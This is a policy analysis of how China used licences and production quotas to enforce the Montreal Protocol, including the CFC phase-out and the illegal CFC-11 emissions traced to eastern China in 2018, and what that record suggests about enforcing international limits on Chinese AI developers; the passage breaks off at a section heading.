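# Chinese state licensing as a means of enforcing international limits on Chinese firms: ozone-depleting chemicals and AI models

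## How an international promise becomes a rule for a Chinese company

A government that signs a treaty limiting an industry makes a promise about companies that are not parties to the treaty. China usually keeps such promises through licensing. Ministries decide which companies may carry on the activity, how much of it they may do and on what conditions, and local officials inspect and fine them. China has for decades used this system to control chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. It now has permit rules for AI models too, but it wrote them for its own purposes. No treaty yet limits AI models as the Montreal Protocol limits these chemicals. Whether Chinese ministries could hold AI companies to an international limit depends on how such permits work in practice, and the ozone rules are the longest-running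 example.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out ozone-depleting substances. It began with CFCs, which were used as refrigerants and to make the bubbles in insulating foam. Industry replaced them with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then with HFCs, which do almost none but strongly warm the climate. The treaty's 2016 Kigali Amendment added HFCs to its controls. China joined the treaty in June 1991 and accepted the amendment in June 2021, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. The treaty classes China as a developing country. Developing countries get 10 to 15 extra years to meet its deadlines and can draw on the Multilateral Fund, which industrialised countries finance (Yang, 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*). China is the largest producer of ozone-depleting substances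 and the Fund's largest beneficiary, with about US$1.58 billion approved by the end of 2025.

The treaty has its own way of counting what a country produces:

counted production = output − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

Feedstock is raw material for other chemicals, and it doesn't count toward a country's production. If a factory makes 1,000 tonnes of a controlled substance, destroys 50 and sells 600 to a plastics plant that turns it into something else, the country's counted production is 350 tonnes. (Consumption is counted production plus imports minus exports.) Feedstock is exempt because it is turned into another chemical, while a refrigerant or a foam-blowing gas ends up in the air. But the exemption makes enforcement harder, because counted and exempt tonnes can come out of the same pipe and an inspector has to know who bought each one.

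### From the treaty to the factory

A treaty binds the Chinese state and rarely places duties directly on a chemical company. Under the National People's Congress's *Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties, the Congress and its Standing Committee ratify the important ones, and the state must carry them out in good faith. Rules from 2022 allow provinces and other local governments to conclude a treaty only with special authority, and require lawyers in the ministries concerned to review the provisions before anyone signs.

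Under Article 31 of the 2023 law, however, carrying out a treaty must not undermine China's sovereignty, national security or public interests. This condition matters little for refrigerants but more for AI, which MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes in *Artificial Intelligence* as a national strategic priority with military uses. Article 31 would give officials a basis in domestic law for interpreting an AI commitment narrowly.

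In *China and Global Environmental Governance*, the legal scholar Ji Hua describes three routes by which an international duty passes from the state to a company. The most common in environmental matters is legislation, either a new instrument or an amendment to an old one. Ji gives the ozone regulation as a typical example. A quicker route is an administrative measure. In 2017, for example, the State Council's General Office issued a notice to keep out foreign waste, a subject of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. The third route is direct application, where a Chinese law provides that the treaty prevails if the two conflict. Ji found such a clause in only two of twenty-seven national laws, one of them on the marine environment. Ji wrote before the 2023 law, but the description still holds because that law requires "due measures" without choosing among the routes.

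The one shortcut is for binding sanctions adopted by the United Nations Security Council. The Foreign Ministry issues a notice, and every organisation and individual in China must obey it. To have the same force, an AI agreement negotiated in the ordinary way would need a regulation, or at least an order from a ministry that already had the power to issue one.

The State Council issued the *Regulations on Administration of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (*消耗臭氧层物质管理条例*) in 2010 and last revised them in December 2023. Article 1 lists fulfilling the Montreal Protocol as one of their purposes. The treaty's limits reach companies through a national plan, which the Ministry of Ecology and Environment (MEE) drafts and the State Council approves. Based on this plan, the ministry sets and publishes a national total for each year's production, use, imports and exports. Companies apply for a share by 31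 October, and the ministry answers by 20 December. The licence it issues specifies the chemical, the permitted use, the quantity and the period.

*中国履行《关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书》国家方案（2025—2030年）*, the Chinese government's plan for 2025 to 2030, starts from a baseline of 29,100 tonnes of HCFC production, weighted by how much harm each chemical does to ozone. A cut of 67.5 percent for 2025 leaves about 9,460 weighted tonnes for the ministry to allocate. The ministry divides this largely by past output, and with narrow exceptions an applicant must already have a record of lawful production or use. This keeps the list of producers short and keeps out most newcomers, which suits a shrinking industry much better than a growing one.

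Other ministries help control imports and exports. The *Administrative Measures for the Import and Export of Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a ministry-level rule that ranks below the regulation, put listed chemicals under a quota licensing system. An exporter must get an approval slip, valid for at most 90 days, and then a licence under the commerce ministry's rules before its goods can clear customs.

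Local environment offices do most of the daily enforcement. They inspect factories, impose most of the fines and report violations to higher offices. The drafters evidently expected some local offices to ignore violations. A higher office may take over a case that a lower one has ignored, and officials who fail to act on a violation face discipline or, in serious cases, prosecution.

The Communist Party oversees the whole process. The 2023 law puts foreign relations under the Party's "centralized and overall leadership", with a central leading body to set strategy and supervise how ministries carry it out. The ozone regulation has a similar clause for the management of chemicals. The ministry issues permits, and neither text gives a Party body its own step in that process. The Party instead influences whether China accepts a limit at all and how much effort officials put into enforcing it.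 A foreign government therefore cannot judge from the regulation alone how firmly China will enforce a limit.

The MEE issues the quotas for ozone-depleting chemicals and, according to Ji, has also had the power to negotiate multilateral environmental treaties, though not exclusively, since a reorganisation in 2018. This combination of roles may not carry over to AI, where the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, reviews models, and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) licenses technology exports.

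### Licence, quota, filing and registration

Chinese rules use several terms for official permission, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens to a company that acts without permission.

A licence is permission that a company must have before it can legally act. The State Council set a fine of 1 million to 5 million yuan for making a controlled chemical without a licence. Officials also confiscate the raw materials, the product and the proceeds, and dismantle the equipment. The top fine is about US$700,000 at the exchange rate used in *China Issues Amended Regulation to Strengthen Its HFC Phasedown* (2024) by IGSD, an environmental policy institute. The 2023 revision of the regulation raised the top fine to five times its previous level.

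A quota is a licence that limits how many tonnes a company may produce, use or import in a year. A producer that exceeds its quota pays a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, a tenth of what an unlicensed producer pays, and loses the illegal output. The ministry also cuts its quota. In serious cases the fine rises to between 500,000 and 1 million yuan and the ministry revokes the licence. For an established producer, losing quota is probably a greater threat than the fine, because it also takes away future sales.

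Filing (*bei'an*) means submitting a dossier to a regulator, which then lists the company or product, but how strict the procedure is varies between Chinese rules. In the ozone system it is a light duty. Sellers, repair firms and recyclers must file, as must companies that use less than 100 tonnes of HCFCs a year for controlled purposes. A company that fails to file is ordered to correct this and fined 5,000 to 20,000 yuan. In AI, filing is much closer to licensing. Public chatbots and the models they run on must pass a review, which MERICS calls "a de-facto licensing regime". In August 2023 the CAC cleared a first group of eleven models for release.

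Registration, *dengji*, is less demanding than filing. In AI regulation, the term covers both applications built on someone else's already filed model and exports that a company reports to MOFCOM. In either case, a company that doesn't register has failed in a duty to report, and the penalty depends on the rule that created the duty.

### The AI developers

An international limit on AI would have to reach at least six Chinese companies. DeepSeek became famous abroad in January 2025, when its R1 model rivalled a leading OpenAI model at reasoning and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by almost 17 percent. Alibaba, the online retailer, makes the Qwen models and has invested in three of the other companies, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has the most popular consumer chatbot in China, Doubao, with 168 million monthly users by MERICS's count. Moonshot AI,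 a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training (Shen 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Zhipu, also called Z.ai, grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. MiniMax sells models under its own name.

Many Chinese companies' AI models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as open-weight, unlike models such as Claude and GPT, which users can reach only through their makers' services.

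Most measurements of how close these companies are to the frontier, the highest capability of the day, compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. They are still a rough guide, because Chinese models dominate the open-weight rankings. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models needed to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its combined index of capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

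These figures may understate the lag somewhat. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), by contrast, put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent in October. But the Chinese state owns China Daily, and a small difference in scores can correspond to a lag of several months. The open-weight figures also leave out Chinese models whose developers withhold the weights, as Alibaba did at first with Qwen 2.5-Max.

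Chinese models seem to trail the best models by three to four months on public tests and perhaps twice that on private ones. Either way, a limit set at the level of today's best models would start to constrain Chinese developers within a year.

### Five questions to ask of any permit

Chemical quotas and AI filings have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable.

1. What exactly is limited? The ozone rules limit tonnes of a listed chemical for listed uses, and feedstock falls outside the national ceiling. An AI limit could apply to the computation that goes into training a model, to what the finished model can do, or to its release. A company can stay within any one of these and still exceed another.

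2. At what point does the permit take effect? A chemical producer needs its licence before it makes the first tonne. Chinese review of chatbots comes before a public launch, by which time the developer has already trained the model.

3. Who can see a breach? Chinese inspectors may enter premises, demand documents and seize goods. Companies must keep their records for at least three years, and large producers must connect automatic monitors to the environment ministry's network. Informants can earn a reward. Even so, Yang judges that China relies more on administrative measures of this kind than on public or independent monitoring.

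4. What does a breach cost? The maximum fine in a regulation can be a poor guide. In November 2019 Chinese customs officers found 1,500 kilograms of an HCFC hidden in a shipment of sponge mats for Uzbekistan, with no export licence. By the account China gave the Ozone Secretariat, they confiscated the chemical and fined the exporter 700 yuan, about US$100, under customs law.

5. Can outsiders check? The ozone regulation gives foreign inspectors no right to enter a Chinese factory, and the treaty's production figures come from governments themselves. But the gases escape and mix into the world's air, where scientists in other countries can measure them, and that is how the breach of 2018 came to light. Training an AI model releases no gas of its own for a foreign station to sample, so other governments would need a different kind of evidence.

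## Ending CFC production by quota, 1991 to 2010

CFCs were the first long trial of China's ozone licensing. An earlier attempt to control ozone-depleting chemicals, in the early 1990s, had relied on grants to individual factories and loosely worded notices, and output had kept growing. Chinese factories made 50,351 tonnes of CFCs in 1997, according to *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ*, the World Bank's results page for a project that helped pay for the phase-out. (The treaty weights tonnes by damage to ozone, which makes little difference for the common CFCs.) In 2007 the environment agency banned CFC production, two and a half years before the treaty's deadline of January 2010.

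### Joining the treaty

China took four years to decide whether to join the Montreal Protocol. In 1987 the State Council asked the National Environmental Protection Agency to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits. (The agency, called "the environment agency" here, became the State Environmental Protection Administration in 1998 and is now the MEE.) In *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Zhao and Ortolano used interviews with officials to reconstruct the dispute that followed. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that imported substitutes would push out Chinese products and close newly opened factories. The State Planning Commission thought that China lacked the money and technology to switch, and that the treaty would slow the economy.

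The Ministry of Light Industry supervised the refrigerator makers, so it wanted China to join the Montreal Protocol. Article 4 of the Protocol prohibits trade between members and non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products that contain them. China could not have sold refrigerators made with CFCs to any member country if it had stayed outside the treaty.

The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty offered developing countries money and technology. Its negotiators had leverage because China was already the largest producer and user of these chemicals in the developing world and could expand quickly. They proposed an international fund at a meeting in Helsinki in 1989 and campaigned for it with India. The parties created the Multilateral Fund on an interim basis in 1990, and China joined the treaty in June 1991.

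The government then set up a National Leading Group for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The environment agency headed the group, and seventeen ministries and national agencies sent liaison officials, by Yang's count. The group made the decisions, and from 1992 a Project Management Office inside the environment agency did the daily work. By 1999 that office had more than 40 staff, half of them temporary, when the whole agency employed about 200 people.

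Several ministries had wanted to lead the work and had argued that the environment agency knew little about managing projects. Zhao and Ortolano think this rivalry made the agency more diligent, because success would strengthen its claim to run other environmental treaties. The office's staff also had personal reasons to do well, because the work brought them training, foreign travel and a say in where the Fund's money went.

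To receive that money, a government had to submit a "country programme" describing the institutions and policies it would use. The State Council approved China's in January 1993, and the Fund's Executive Committee approved it in March.

### Grants without a national ceiling

The country programme set voluntary targets for 1996. That year, China's production of ozone-depleting substances was 94 percent above target and its consumption was 65 percent above.

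Weak rules were part of the problem. Before 1997, Chinese agencies had issued about 30 policies and regulations on these chemicals, mostly as circulars, which have the lowest rank in Chinese law. Most of the rules were meant to stop new companies from making or using the chemicals and exempted existing ones. The circulars generally contained no procedures or penalties, and nobody had set aside money to enforce them.

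The environment agency had also left out the local environmental bureaus, which normally enforce its rules. It argued this kept procedures simple, but some bureaus suspected it wanted to keep control of the Fund's money. Some local officials first heard of a project when they were invited to certify the finished plant.

Without the bureaus, the agency couldn't check the figures it received. Industrial ministries collected the data, often late and inaccurately, and had a reason to overstate consumption because higher figures could bring more aid. More than 1,000 small foam factories received nothing from the Fund, and many of their managers didn't know that the Fund or the CFC limits existed.

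The Fund paid for one project at a time, so each factory applied for a grant, waited and then converted its equipment. A later World Bank project grouped companies together, but the World Bank (2014) found even this approach slow and costly. Neither approach gave China control over national production or consumption. If one refrigerator factory used a grant to give up CFCs while its competitors expanded, the country's total use could still rise. China's consumption of ozone-depleting substances grew by more than 12 percent a year between 1986 and 1997.

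In 1997 the environment agency gave the local bureaus responsibility for collecting data, enforcing the rules and managing projects. Their inspectors could now visit factories to check what managers had reported, and the agency could compare the bureaus' figures with those from the ministries. The Fund also began to pay for phase-outs across whole industries, starting with halons, the fire-extinguishing chemicals that do even more damage to ozone than CFCs. The British minister Clare Short told Parliament about the halon deal, which allotted US$62 million to end 99 percent of Chinese production and consumption by 2006 (Hansard 1997).

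### How the quota worked

China's permit system for ozone-depleting chemicals dates from 1999, according to the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's explanatory note on its draft 2024 hydrofluorocarbon quotas (*《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*). Officials set a separate quota for each chemical.

Controls usually begin before quotas do. Yang found that the environment ministry typically bans new production capacity a couple of years before the treaty freezes output. The timing matters because a company that expects a quota based on past output has a reason to build more plants and run them hard. The ministry saw this happen later with HFCs, when producers kept supply plentiful during the years that would determine their quotas. A ban on new capacity limits this buildup, although existing plants can still increase output to their full capacity.

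Once the quota began, the environment agency set a national ceiling on CFC production and divided it among the producers. It lowered the ceiling each year in line with the phase-out plan. Producers could sell their quotas to one another or to the government, so that for any one plant:

permitted output = quota received + quota bought − quota sold

When one plant sold quota to another, production moved between them but the national total did not change. This allowed production to concentrate in the plants that could still run profitably while the less efficient ones closed.

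The agency paid for closures through an annual auction. Producers could offer to shut all or part of a production line at a stated price per kilogram, adjusted for damage to ozone. The agency accepted the cheapest offers first until it had spent that year's money, and paid each winner the price it had asked for.

Suppose national production is 50,000 tonnes, roughly the 1997 level, and next year's ceiling is 45,000, so the agency has to remove 5,000 tonnes. Plant A offers to give up 2,000 tonnes for $2.50 a kilogram, plant B offers 3,000 tonnes for $3, and plant C offers 4,000 tonnes for $4. The agency accepts the first two offers, pays A $5 million and B $9 million, and cancels their quotas. C keeps its 4,000-tonne quota. If C's owners later decide to stop production, they can sell the quota to plant D. D may then make 4,000 tonnes more, and the national total stays at 45,000.

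The plants and prices in this example are hypothetical, but the prices are of the right order of magnitude. The Fund eventually promised US$150 million to close an industry that had produced 50,351 tonnes in 1997, or just under $3 per kilogram of annual output.

Zhao and Ortolano argue that competition pushed companies to bid close to their true costs. This is likely when many plants compete, but with only a few left, a producer could guess its rivals' bids and raise its own.

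To keep closed plants from reopening, the World Bank's project required companies that had used the chemicals to dismantle their old equipment, and inspectors certified that they had done so. Local officials also made unannounced spot checks, as Yang describes.

China had to limit trade in CFCs as well as production, because a country that closed its factories and bought CFCs abroad would still break the treaty's limit on consumption. According to Dong (2025), an official at the environment ministry, China's import and export rules date from 1999, and the joint office that applies them dates from 2000. The office brings together the environment ministry, the commerce ministry and customs. By 2006 the government was announcing a limit on CFC imports under a policy of cutting consumption every year, according to a notice republished by BRICS Info.

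### The agreement to close the CFC plants

The Fund's Executive Committee approved the main deal in March 1999. China would receive US$150 million over ten years to reduce CFC production in stages and close all its production capacity, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999). Brazil, Canada, China, India, Italy and the United States had drafted the terms together. In 1999 the committee released US$21.8 million for the first two instalments, about 15 percent of the total. Later that year India got a similar agreement worth US$82 million. The Chinese deal also covered policy training for all local environmental protection bodies, according to the trade publication edie.

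The money reached China through the World Bank as trustee. The World Bank's *Ozone Projects Trust Fund Grant Agreement* (1997) set out the basic terms and provided up to US$100 million, starting with halons. The Bank designed the arrangement for use in other industries as well, and CFC production was added to the project later. The project's total eventually reached US$440 million.

Before the agreement could take effect and China could receive the foreign money, China had to have a production quota for halons in force, under a regulation that the Bank found acceptable.

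After that, the environment agency had to submit a programme each year for each industry. Each programme included a target in tonnes, a budget, the policies China would apply and the action it would take at particular companies. The agency then signed contracts that paid companies a fixed amount for each unit they cut. The Bank released the year's money for these contracts in three parts.

| Share of the year's money | What China had to show first |
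| --- | --- |
| 50% | An approved programme for the year, and national production within the previous year's target (or, if that year's figures were incomplete, no more than 80% of the target used in the first nine months) |
| 30% | Full-year production within the previous year's target, and signed contracts for enough cuts to meet the new one |
| 20% | A satisfactory progress report, and an independent audit of the previous year's programme |

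The tests based on the previous year did not apply when an industry first entered the scheme. For later years, the nine-month rule applied. If one year's target was 40,000 tonnes, for example, China could draw the first half of the next year's money only if it had produced no more than 32,000 tonnes by the end of September.

These conditions applied to the national total, so if some plants made too much, the next payment could be late even if another company had closed its line as promised. This gave the environment agency a strong reason to watch every producer, including those that had signed no contract. The agency's management fee, up to 1.5 percent of each year's amount, came in the same three parts. At that rate, the agency would have earned at most US$2.25 million on US$150 million.

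An independent audit agency, on terms the Bank had accepted, had to report on each year's programme by 1 July of the following year. Separate auditors examined the accounts, and China had to repay any money spent outside the agreement. This outside scrutiny was much closer than the ozone regulation provides for. But an audit of a programme begins with known plants and declared output, so it could easily miss a workshop that had never applied for a quota.

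### From 50,000 tonnes to almost none

The treaty allowed developing countries to phase out CFCs more slowly than China did. From July 1999, their production and consumption of CFCs could not exceed the 1995–97 average. Both then had to fall to 50 percent below that average in 2005, 85 percent below it in 2007 and zero in 2010.

IndexMundi's *Consumption of ozone-depleting CFCs in ODP metric tons*, which republishes United Nations data, lists China's consumption as 75,291 tonnes in 1995, 47,089 in 1996 and 51,076 in 1997, an average of 57,819. Based on that average, China had to stay below 28,909 tonnes in 2005 and 8,673 in 2007. Consumption had already fallen to 17,903 tonnes in 2004, 69 percent below the average and well under the 2005 limit.

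Production was a closer call at first. It reached a peak of 55,000 tonnes in 1998, the year before the freeze, by UNEP's count. Zhao and Ortolano report that output in 1999 was only slightly below the permitted level, whereas consumption was about 17 percent below. (The United Nations series implies a larger margin for consumption, 26 percent.)

China's environment agency banned CFC production from 1 July 2007 and gave companies until 15 August to demolish their equipment, according to China Dialogue's *China to ban CFCs*. Only six CFC plants were left by then. Five closed at a ceremony on 1 July, which cut national production to about 550 tonnes, 1 percent of its peak, according to UN News' *China closes ozone depleting chemical plants as part of UN initiative*. The remainder was for metered-dose inhalers, which people use to treat asthma, according to a copy of UNEP's announcement kept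 by the Global Policy Forum.

According to the World Bank, all six plants closed that day. The difference probably comes from the supply of CFCs for inhalers, since the Bank's results table shows zero production apart from the quantities the treaty allows for essential uses.

China had financial reasons to finish early. Officials told Zhao and Ortolano that they expected a fast phase-out to cost less overall. They also worried that rich countries would lose interest in the treaty and stop paying. The Fund was nearly US$10 million short at a meeting in December 1994, and by November 1999 donors were US$124 million behind on their contributions for earlier years. The World Bank's project later included a separate plan to phase out CFCs and halons faster.

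### Why producers complied

The small number of plants made the quota practical to enforce. By 2007 inspectors had only six CFC producers to watch, whereas the phase-out of all ozone-depleting chemicals involved almost 1,000 companies in 31 industries, according to a vice-minister cited in Hou (2019). Chemical plants are large and fixed, so they are also easier to find than CFC users such as foam workshops, which can be small and obscure. China also focused on producers with HCFCs, for which only 22 companies applied for production quotas in 2020, according to the appliance-industry body CHEAA.

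Producers also faced a shrinking market with a fixed end date. Their outlook had been good in the mid-1990s, as industrialised countries stopped making CFCs in 1996 and Chinese exports to South-East Asia grew. But the freeze of July 1999 applied to developing countries in general, and all of them faced a final deadline of 2010, as India Environment Portal's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* (1999) noted. A plant owner who refused compensation could hope for about ten more years of shrinking legal sales. A payment of around $3 per kilogram of annual output may have looked attractive by comparison, depending on the plant's profits.

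CFC producers could also move into HCFCs, which the treaty still allowed. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) reports that China was by then the world's largest producer of HCFCs, and that the Fund was promising up to US$380 million to close that industry too, including idle capacity. The move to HCFCs was not attractive at first. The World Bank noted that in the 1990s making ozone-depleting chemicals was increasingly profitable, while the alternatives were uncompetitive because of safety concerns or limited supply.

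Exports mattered most to the companies that bought CFCs. Refrigerator makers wanted to meet European requirements, and in 1993 they persuaded the government to create an environmental label for models made with little or no CFC. By July 1998, 27 of China's fewer than 40 refrigerator manufacturers had earned the label. Many of them sold mainly at home and expected the label to help them there. *China's story of eliminating Freon* (2019), by the state broadcaster CGTN, quotes Jiang Feng, who said the appliance industry needed to export more and linked its success abroad to the phase-out projects. As refrigerator makers switched away from CFCs, CFC producers lost customers with or without inspections.

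### Money or the permit

Zhao and Ortolano consider the Fund the dominant incentive. China's conduct before 1991 supports this view, since it refused to join the treaty until the Fund existed. In 1996 the government still promised to meet the treaty's requirements only if it received enough money and technology. Many of the people Zhao and Ortolano interviewed worked in agencies that handled the Fund's money or wanted a share of it, so these interviewees may have stressed the Fund more than others would. Zhao and Ortolano also give weight to China's wish to look like a responsible power, which China spent money to support, paying about US$2.2 million to host the treaty's annual meeting in Beijing in 1999.

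But money alone had already failed. China missed its 1996 targets even though three World Bank ozone projects for the country had been approved between 1993 and 1995. Grants changed the factories that received them but did not limit the others.

It is harder to tell whether a quota could have worked without money. The early circulars came with little funding for enforcement and achieved little, but they also exempted existing plants and set no numerical limits, so their failure is poor evidence against a proper quota. The State Council's 2010 regulation, with the fines described earlier, doesn't settle the question either, because it came after CFC production had ended. The environment agency had run the quota without it for a decade.

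CFC consumption grew by about 8 percent in both 1997 and 1998, fell by 22 percent in 1999 and kept falling every year to 2004. Zhao and Ortolano report that observers credit much of the decline to quotas and bidding. But the quota and the industry-wide payments began at almost the same time, soon after local bureaus started inspections, so the timing of the decline does not help separate the effect of the quota from that of the payments.

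The grant agreement is better evidence, because donors would not have needed its terms if they had believed compensation was sufficient. The Bank would not begin paying until a quota was in force for the first industry, and it kept paying only if national output stayed within the target. The payments made closure acceptable to plant owners and to the ministries that had once opposed the treaty, and the quota stopped other plants from making up the lost output.

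China's response to methyl bromide, a pesticide, also shows the limits of funding, because the prospect of aid was slow to win over ministries whose producers had no proven substitute. The treaty's 1992 amendment introduced controls on the pesticide, and China had to ratify it to get further aid for reducing methyl bromide. The environment agency wanted to ratify, but the Ministry of Agriculture and the State Bureau of Tobacco Monopoly objected because no one had yet tested substitutes under Chinese farming conditions. China joined the amendment only in April 2003, more than ten years after the parties adopted it.

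The Fund probably explains why China accepted the limit and finished early, and the quota explains why national output fell once China had accepted it. An international AI limit that did not compensate developers would have to rely on permits alone, and the CFC phase-out does not show whether that would work.

No one tested during the phase-out how well the ban would hold after the payments ended. In February 2015 the World Bank's independent evaluators rated the risk to the project's results "negligible to low". Illegal CFC-11 was already reaching the atmosphere by then, and scientists reported it in 2018.

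## The illegal CFC-11 found in 2018

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, and the treaty's final deadline passed in 2010, but emissions rose after 2012. No inspector or treaty body noticed, and the first public evidence came in May 2018 from scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government agency that samples air at remote sites around the world.

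### A slower fall in the atmosphere

CFC-11 doesn't vanish from the air when factories stop making it. Old foam and refrigerators keep leaking, and in 2008 they still held about 1.4 million tonnes, a stock that scientists call the bank. Meanwhile, chemical reactions high in the atmosphere slowly destroy the gas. So:

yearly change in the atmosphere = emissions − destruction

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) assumed that CFC-11 lasts 57.5 years on average, which means the atmosphere destroys about 1.7 percent of it a year. From 2002 to 2012 the measured concentration fell by only 0.85 percent a year, so emissions were replacing about half of what was lost. The decline should have sped up as the CFC-11 left in older products ran down, but it slowed to about 0.4 percent a year between mid-2015 and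 mid-2017.

The scientists converted this into tonnes with a simple model that divides the atmosphere into a few large boxes and tracks the air moving between them. They estimated emissions of 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014 to 2016, a rise of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25 percent. That margin is one standard deviation, so if the model is right, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true rise is between 8,000 and 18,000 tonnes a year.

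Changes in the winds could have made the model's estimate wrong. If less CFC-11 reaches the upper atmosphere, less of it breaks down, and the concentration falls more slowly even without new emissions. Montzka's team ran more detailed simulations using the recorded weather. These suggested that the simple model might have overstated the rise in emissions by as much as half, which would leave a rise of about 6,500 tonnes a year. But with emissions held constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the real one.

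Most industry is in the Northern Hemisphere, so northern air contains slightly more CFC-11 than southern air. After 2012 this difference grew by 50 percent. Winds did not explain this growth either, because in the simulations the difference grew only when emissions did.

Air samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii suggested that the CFC-11 came from eastern Asia, which emits large amounts of HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, and dichloromethane, a solvent. Every autumn since 2009, samples with more HCFC-22 had also contained more dichloromethane. After 2012, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with them.

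Old products were an unlikely source. To explain the measurements, the share of the bank (the CFC-11 still held in those products) that leaks each year would have had to double over 15 years. Emissions from demolishing old buildings should also have risen first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but emissions from the United States fell between 2008 and 2014. The treaty's technical panel estimated that the world would have to scrap 13 million large refrigerators every year to release 13,000 tonnes annually (cited in Feng, *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*). Some CFC-11 forms by accident when factories make other chemicals, but Montzka's team expected the amount to be small and thought that factories would capture most of it. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

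This is an argument by elimination, and in May 2018 it could not name a country, let alone a factory.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Mauna Loa is too far from Asia to show which region a gas came from. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan are much closer and measure the air often enough to record a spike whenever the wind brings pollution from the mainland. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used these measurements in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019).

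The scientists model how the weather carries gas from each part of the region to the stations. The model predicts what the instruments should have recorded for any assumed map of emissions, and the scientists look for the map that best fits the real readings. If readings spike only when the air has crossed a certain province, that map shows more emissions there.

Rigby's team attributed at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China*. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021), a later analysis of data from the same two stations, estimates the region's emissions at 7,200 ± 1,500 tonnes a year for 2008 to 2012. Its figures imply about 15,000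 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2017, roughly double.

The stations locate where the gas escapes, which may be far from where it was made. If a hidden plant in one province supplied foam makers in another, most of the spike would appear over the foam makers. The two stations also cover only the regions near them, so the estimate for China is a minimum share of the global rise and provides little evidence about who caused the rest.

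### The undercover investigation

Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a non-profit that investigates environmental crime, had approached Chinese companies directly. In June 2018 it named eight companies in four provinces that were using CFC-11 to make foam, and The New York Times supported the finding with its own reporting, according to BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories*. In July, EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) raised the count to 18 companies in ten provinces. The group had contacted 25 producers of foam or its ingredients, according to Global Insulation (2018).

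Company staff spoke freely about using CFC-11, and EIA's Avipsa Mahapatra told UPI (2018) that they were "quite blasé" about it. The CFC-11 was in the "white agent", a ready-mixed liquid that foam makers use to produce polyurethane and that also contains flame retardants and other additives. An inspector can't see CFC-11 in such a mixture and has to test for it. Traders told EIA that some companies made their own CFC-11 while others bought it from factories whose locations they would not disclose. Several said CFC-11 was easy to export inside the mixture.

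EIA estimated that Chinese foam makers released between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017. This falls within the range that Montzka's team estimated from atmospheric measurements, which is encouraging because the two methods have almost nothing in common. But EIA extrapolated to an industry of thousands from a small group of companies that it had not chosen at random, so the five-digit precision means little.

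The finding that companies used CFC-11 is more reliable than the estimate of how common its use was. People rarely confess to a crime they aren't committing, but a salesman might exaggerate how common it is. In November 2018, EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* added laboratory tests that confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples supplied by some of the same companies.

### Why foam makers went back to it

The legal alternative was HCFC-141b, a blowing agent that the treaty was also phasing out. China began to cut the use of HCFC-141b in foam in 2013, around the time that demand for insulation was growing. The government had tightened fire and energy-efficiency standards for buildings in 2012, and a richer urban population wanted more refrigerated food. Yang cites EIA's explanation that the new standards and the shrinking supply together pushed up the price of HCFCs.

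One company representative told EIA that HCFC-141b cost US$150 a tonne more than CFC-11. Traders also said CFC-11 made better foam. An industry insider told Feng that newer blowing agents that don't harm the ozone layer were expensive and that foreign multinationals controlled the supply.

The environment ministry made secret, illegal production of CFC-11 more profitable when it cut the supply of HCFC-141b, and it was not looking for CFC-11. Yang notes that regulators had not expected the chemical to return and lacked the procedures, equipment and penalties to deal with it.

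The foam industry's many small companies made the problem worse. According to Global Insulation, EIA thought that up to 3,500 small and medium-sized companies might have switched to CFC-11. China has only about 50 producers of ozone-depleting substances, and officials control them with quotas and frequent inspections. Watching every foam maker as closely would have cost far more for each tonne of gas.

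### China's response

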